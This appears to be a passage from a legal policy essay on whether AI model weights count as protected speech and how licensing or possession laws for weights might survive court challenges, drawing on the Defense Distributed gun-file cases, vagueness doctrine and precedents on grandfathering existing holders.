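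### The argument that the First Amendment protects only the algorithms

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, but not its weights. Engineers write the algorithms in languages such as Python, discuss them and learn them in university courses. The weights are instructions to a machine, and nobody discusses billions of them individually. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architecture may be expressive even though its lift shafts and foundations are not. Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) also relies on the difference between code that people read and weights that machines read.

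Mark and Scher liken weights to object code, the machine-readable version of a program, but they overstate *Bernstein* when they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code. According to the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence of expressive uses. In a 2001 case about a program that unlocked DVDs, the Second Circuit assumed that source code and object code could both be speech. It still upheld the law against distributing the program because the law was aimed at what the program did.

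The fact that people can't read weights therefore doesn't settle whether sharing them is expression. Some researchers also use weights to communicate. A researcher who edits part of a model to make it forget a fact and shares the result lets colleagues check a claim that words alone could not prove. This is quite close to what Bernstein wanted to do. By contrast, a company that stores Heron to answer customers' questions doesn't communicate anything by keeping the file.

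### Files for printed guns

The closest test so far is the litigation over files for making guns on 3D printers. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, published files for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. It sued the State Department in 2015, arguing that a requirement to get approval before publishing was a prior restraint. The Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the requirement but did not decide the free-speech question. The government settled in 2018, and the settlement set no precedent. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?*, a State Department spokesman confirmed that the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably have lost on First Amendment grounds.

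New Jersey then made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who was not a licensed or registered gun manufacturer. Whether sharing a file is legal therefore depends on the recipient's licence, as it would if a licensed company gave Heron to an unlicensed one.

In February 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of Defense Distributed's challenge to the law. It held that code can be speech, but that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. It rejected the comparison with musical scores, because playing music is always expressive while a program can do a job without expressing anything. Whoever claims protection has to show that the use of the code in question communicates ideas. A court should consider:

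- the technical nature of the code, such as whether people can read it
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine
- what the code is for
- what it communicates, if anything

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint contained too little information about the gun files for the Third Circuit to apply this test. The court therefore did not decide whether the files were speech. Defense Distributed had declined the trial court's offer to let it add the missing information.

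Under this test, a company that only runs Heron for customers would probably have no claim, but a laboratory that shares edited weights with other researchers would have a reasonable one. A possession law could therefore be valid against the company and invalid against the laboratory, a risk that a research exemption would reduce.

Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the US Supreme Court to follow *Junger* instead. The company wants courts to treat code as speech if it communicates anything, and to consider what the code does only when deciding whether a restriction is justified. It points out that its files do not run by themselves and that making a gun also takes other software, equipment and human judgement. Model weights don't run by themselves either. The order matters because a government has to justify restricting speech, but needs very little justification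 to restrict something that is not speech. A government can still win after a court finds that code is speech, as the DVD case shows.

New Jersey first chose not to respond to the petition in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket. The Court asked for a response, and the state filed one on November 25. By early December, the Court had not decided whether to hear the case. The petition also raises a dispute about whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, so the Court could hear it without addressing code.

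A federal court in Florida has adopted the Third Circuit's test in a dispute over California's attempt to stop a Florida designer from sharing gun files online. The court refused him temporary protection because he had not supplied enough facts. *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit* (2026), from the gun-news site AmmoLand, says he has stopped publishing new designs for fear of liability. Uncertainty about what a law covers could discourage AI researchers in the same way, even before any court rules.

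No court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question for software in general. The Third Circuit did not decide whether New Jersey's law was a prior restraint or how strong a justification it needed. Because that law punishes distribution, even a final ruling on it would not settle whether a state can punish possession. Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thinks it should matter a lot that the technology is a large *language* model. But he wants his allies to get beyond the slogan "code is speech" and find cases with facts that would persuade a judge.

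### What a licensing law would need to survive

Mark and Scher think that even if a court decided that the First Amendment protects weights, limits on releasing them or offering API access could still be lawful as an "administrative prior restraint", like a permit for a march. The scheme would need clear standards and prompt decisions. Applicants would need to be able to challenge a refusal in court, where the government would have to justify it.

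An order forbidding a particular publication is much harder to defend. The government has to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. That test comes from the 1971 case about the Pentagon Papers, a leaked history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, a judge blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, and an attempt to suppress a leaked model might end the same way.

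A licensing scheme needs a stronger justification if it targets what a model says. If officials refuse a licence because a model will explain how to make a biological weapon, a court may treat the rule as a restriction on content. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A rule based only on training computation would face a less demanding legal standard. Drafters therefore face a trade-off, because a rule based on dangerous abilities is closer to the purpose of the law but easier to attack in court.

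Mark and Scher think a rule about biological weapons could pass even the harder test. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully, without proof that an attack was imminent. They are less sure about a rule based on the risk of losing control of AI, which some judges may find too abstract. *Holder* is also weaker support than they suggest, because it concerned help given directly to known terrorist groups, and a developer that publishes weights for everyone is not working with any such group.

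Applied to possession licences, the four safeguards would rule out some features of the 2024 American model bill, such as letting officials score an applicant's reputation. They would also be a reason to grant a temporary licence if the authority missed its deadline.

European and Canadian law gives legislatures more room to restrict expression. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information but allows restrictions that are necessary and proportionate, and Canada's Charter works similarly. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a ban on possessing child pornography but added exceptions for some private material that people had created themselves. A court could similarly add an exception for researchers to an overly broad law on weights and uphold the rest.

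### Can a holder tell whether a model is covered?

An American court can also strike down a law for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it gives officials so little guidance that it encourages discriminatory enforcement. Defense Distributed argued that New Jersey's law was vague because it covered files that "may be used" to program a printer, and a file that is useful to one programmer may be useless to another. The Third Circuit disagreed, because a law is vague when it is unclear what fact must be proved, not when that fact is hard to prove.

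By that standard, a compute threshold is not vague. Heron took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, which is either above the limit or not. A student with a copy may have no way to find out which, but that is a reason to require proof of fault, not to strike down the law. The Sanders and Casar definition, which covers systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, is more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. Two experts with the same test results could disagree about how broad the range must be and which humans to compare the model with.

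| Legal test | Can a holder tell in advance? | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Only with the developer's figure or a good estimate | Efficient new models fall below it, and cheaper computing pushes ordinary ones above it |
| Capability test | Only by testing the model, and only if the law fixes the procedure | Abilities that once worried officials become common |
| Published list of models | Yes, for an unmodified copy | New models are missing until officials add them |

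Numerical thresholds can go out of date within months. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 included tens of billions of weights in its definition of a powerful model. NTIA noted in 2024 that Meta's Llama 3 8B, released that April with only 8 billion weights, beat the older 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several benchmarks. A compute threshold has the same weakness. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations would take only 1.25 × 10^25 three years later. A size test can also miss specialised models. NTIA pointed out that some tools for designing biological molecules had only hundreds of millions of weights.

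A capability test goes out of date more slowly because it directly measures the capabilities that concern lawmakers. But a model's score can rise when it has more time to reason or better software tools, so the law would have to specify those conditions too.

A published list is by far the clearest rule for holders, but it is slow to update. US law requires officials to review the list of dangerous viruses and toxins at least every two years, which would be much too slow for AI. People can also alter a listed model so that it no longer matches the list. Drug laws have the same problem with slightly altered molecules, so some countries banned substances "substantially similar" to listed ones. That closed a gap but brought back the uncertainty that a list avoids.

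A sensible law would use each test for a different purpose. Developers know how much computation they used, so a compute threshold can determine who has to report a new model. Officials can then test its abilities and decide whether to list it. An ordinary holder should be guilty only if the model was on the list and they had been given a few weeks to respond. These conditions should not protect someone who knowingly buys stolen weights that the developer never released.

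### The case for open weights

Independent research is the best-known reason to let people hold weights. Researchers who have the weights can examine what happens inside a model, test whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Researchers who can only send questions to a hosted model see only its answers. The developer can also change or withdraw that model at any time, and the terms of use may forbid tests that would embarrass the developer. If researchers needed a licence to hold weights, their access would depend on an authority that might not welcome criticism of models it had approved.

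Open weights also help competition, because a company with its own copy can change hosting provider without changing model. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights strengthen competition and extend American leadership. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument because it rents out servers that can run such models.

The strongest argument against possession licences is about resilience. When Anthropic switched off the two models in June 2026, a hospital that relied on them could have done nothing, while one with its own copy of an open model could have carried on. A government could also use the power to cut off access against people it disliked. A possession licence would restore much of that power, because the state could end a hospital's right to keep its copy as easily as it could restrict an API.

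The main reply is that nobody can recall published weights, so wrongly publishing a model may be a permanent mistake, whereas a developer that wrongly withholds one can release it later. This strongly supports caution before the first release of a model with a dangerous ability, but only weakly supports restricting a model when an equally capable one is already public.

Developers can compromise between full release and secrecy. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that opening each component of an AI system has its own trade-offs. A developer could, for example, publish its training methods and let outside researchers examine the weights in a secure building. That would preserve much of the research benefit, but it would do little for competition and nothing for resilience, since the developer could still cut off everyone's access.

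In 2024, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out future restrictions. It warned that banning releases would make it harder to gather that evidence. It recommended considering restrictions only if open models added substantially more risk than benefit, compared with what people could already do without them.

American policy since then has mostly favoured openness. The now-withdrawn export rule of January 2025 exempted published weights, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release open models. No federal rule appears to require permission to publish weights or to keep a copy.

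### People who already have a copy

A possession law would also affect people who downloaded a model when nobody needed a licence. The US Constitution prohibits punishing them for the download, but keeping the file after the law takes effect is new conduct. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court upheld the seizure of liquor that a Georgia man had bought lawfully before the state banned possessing it.

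The gentlest option is to exempt existing copies. When Congress banned new machine guns for civilians in 1986, it let owners keep the ones they already lawfully had. That works for guns because they have serial numbers. A new copy of a model's weights can pass for an old one because anyone can change a file's date. An exemption therefore has to cover either the whole model or a list of named holders.

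Registration would produce such a list, but it can conflict with the right not to incriminate oneself. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a man for failing to register an illegal gun, because registering meant confessing to a crime. Congress then restricted the use of registration records as evidence. A law on weights would need a similar restriction, or the people whose copies were most legally doubtful would have the strongest reason not to register. Registration would also work badly for a popular open model, because many downloaders would never hear about the deadline.

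Surrender is even less suitable, because only honest holders would comply. It also raises the question of compensation.

When Britain banned most handguns in 1997, the government paid owners for the guns they surrendered, but the right payment for a free download is hard to calculate. The main loss may be the work built on it. A company that has spent £300,000 fine-tuning an open model on its own records should be able to recover some of that money, though American law would not necessarily require this. In 2018, the US government told owners of bump stocks, which let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun, to destroy or surrender them without compensation. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the government had no power to make the rule, but many owners had already complied. Holders of weights should therefore be able to lock their files instead of deleting them until the courts have ruled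 on the law.

Exempting every model published before the law takes effect is the fairest and most practical choice. Few organisations hold private weights, so the authority could register each holder and issue a temporary licence that lasts until it decides the full application.
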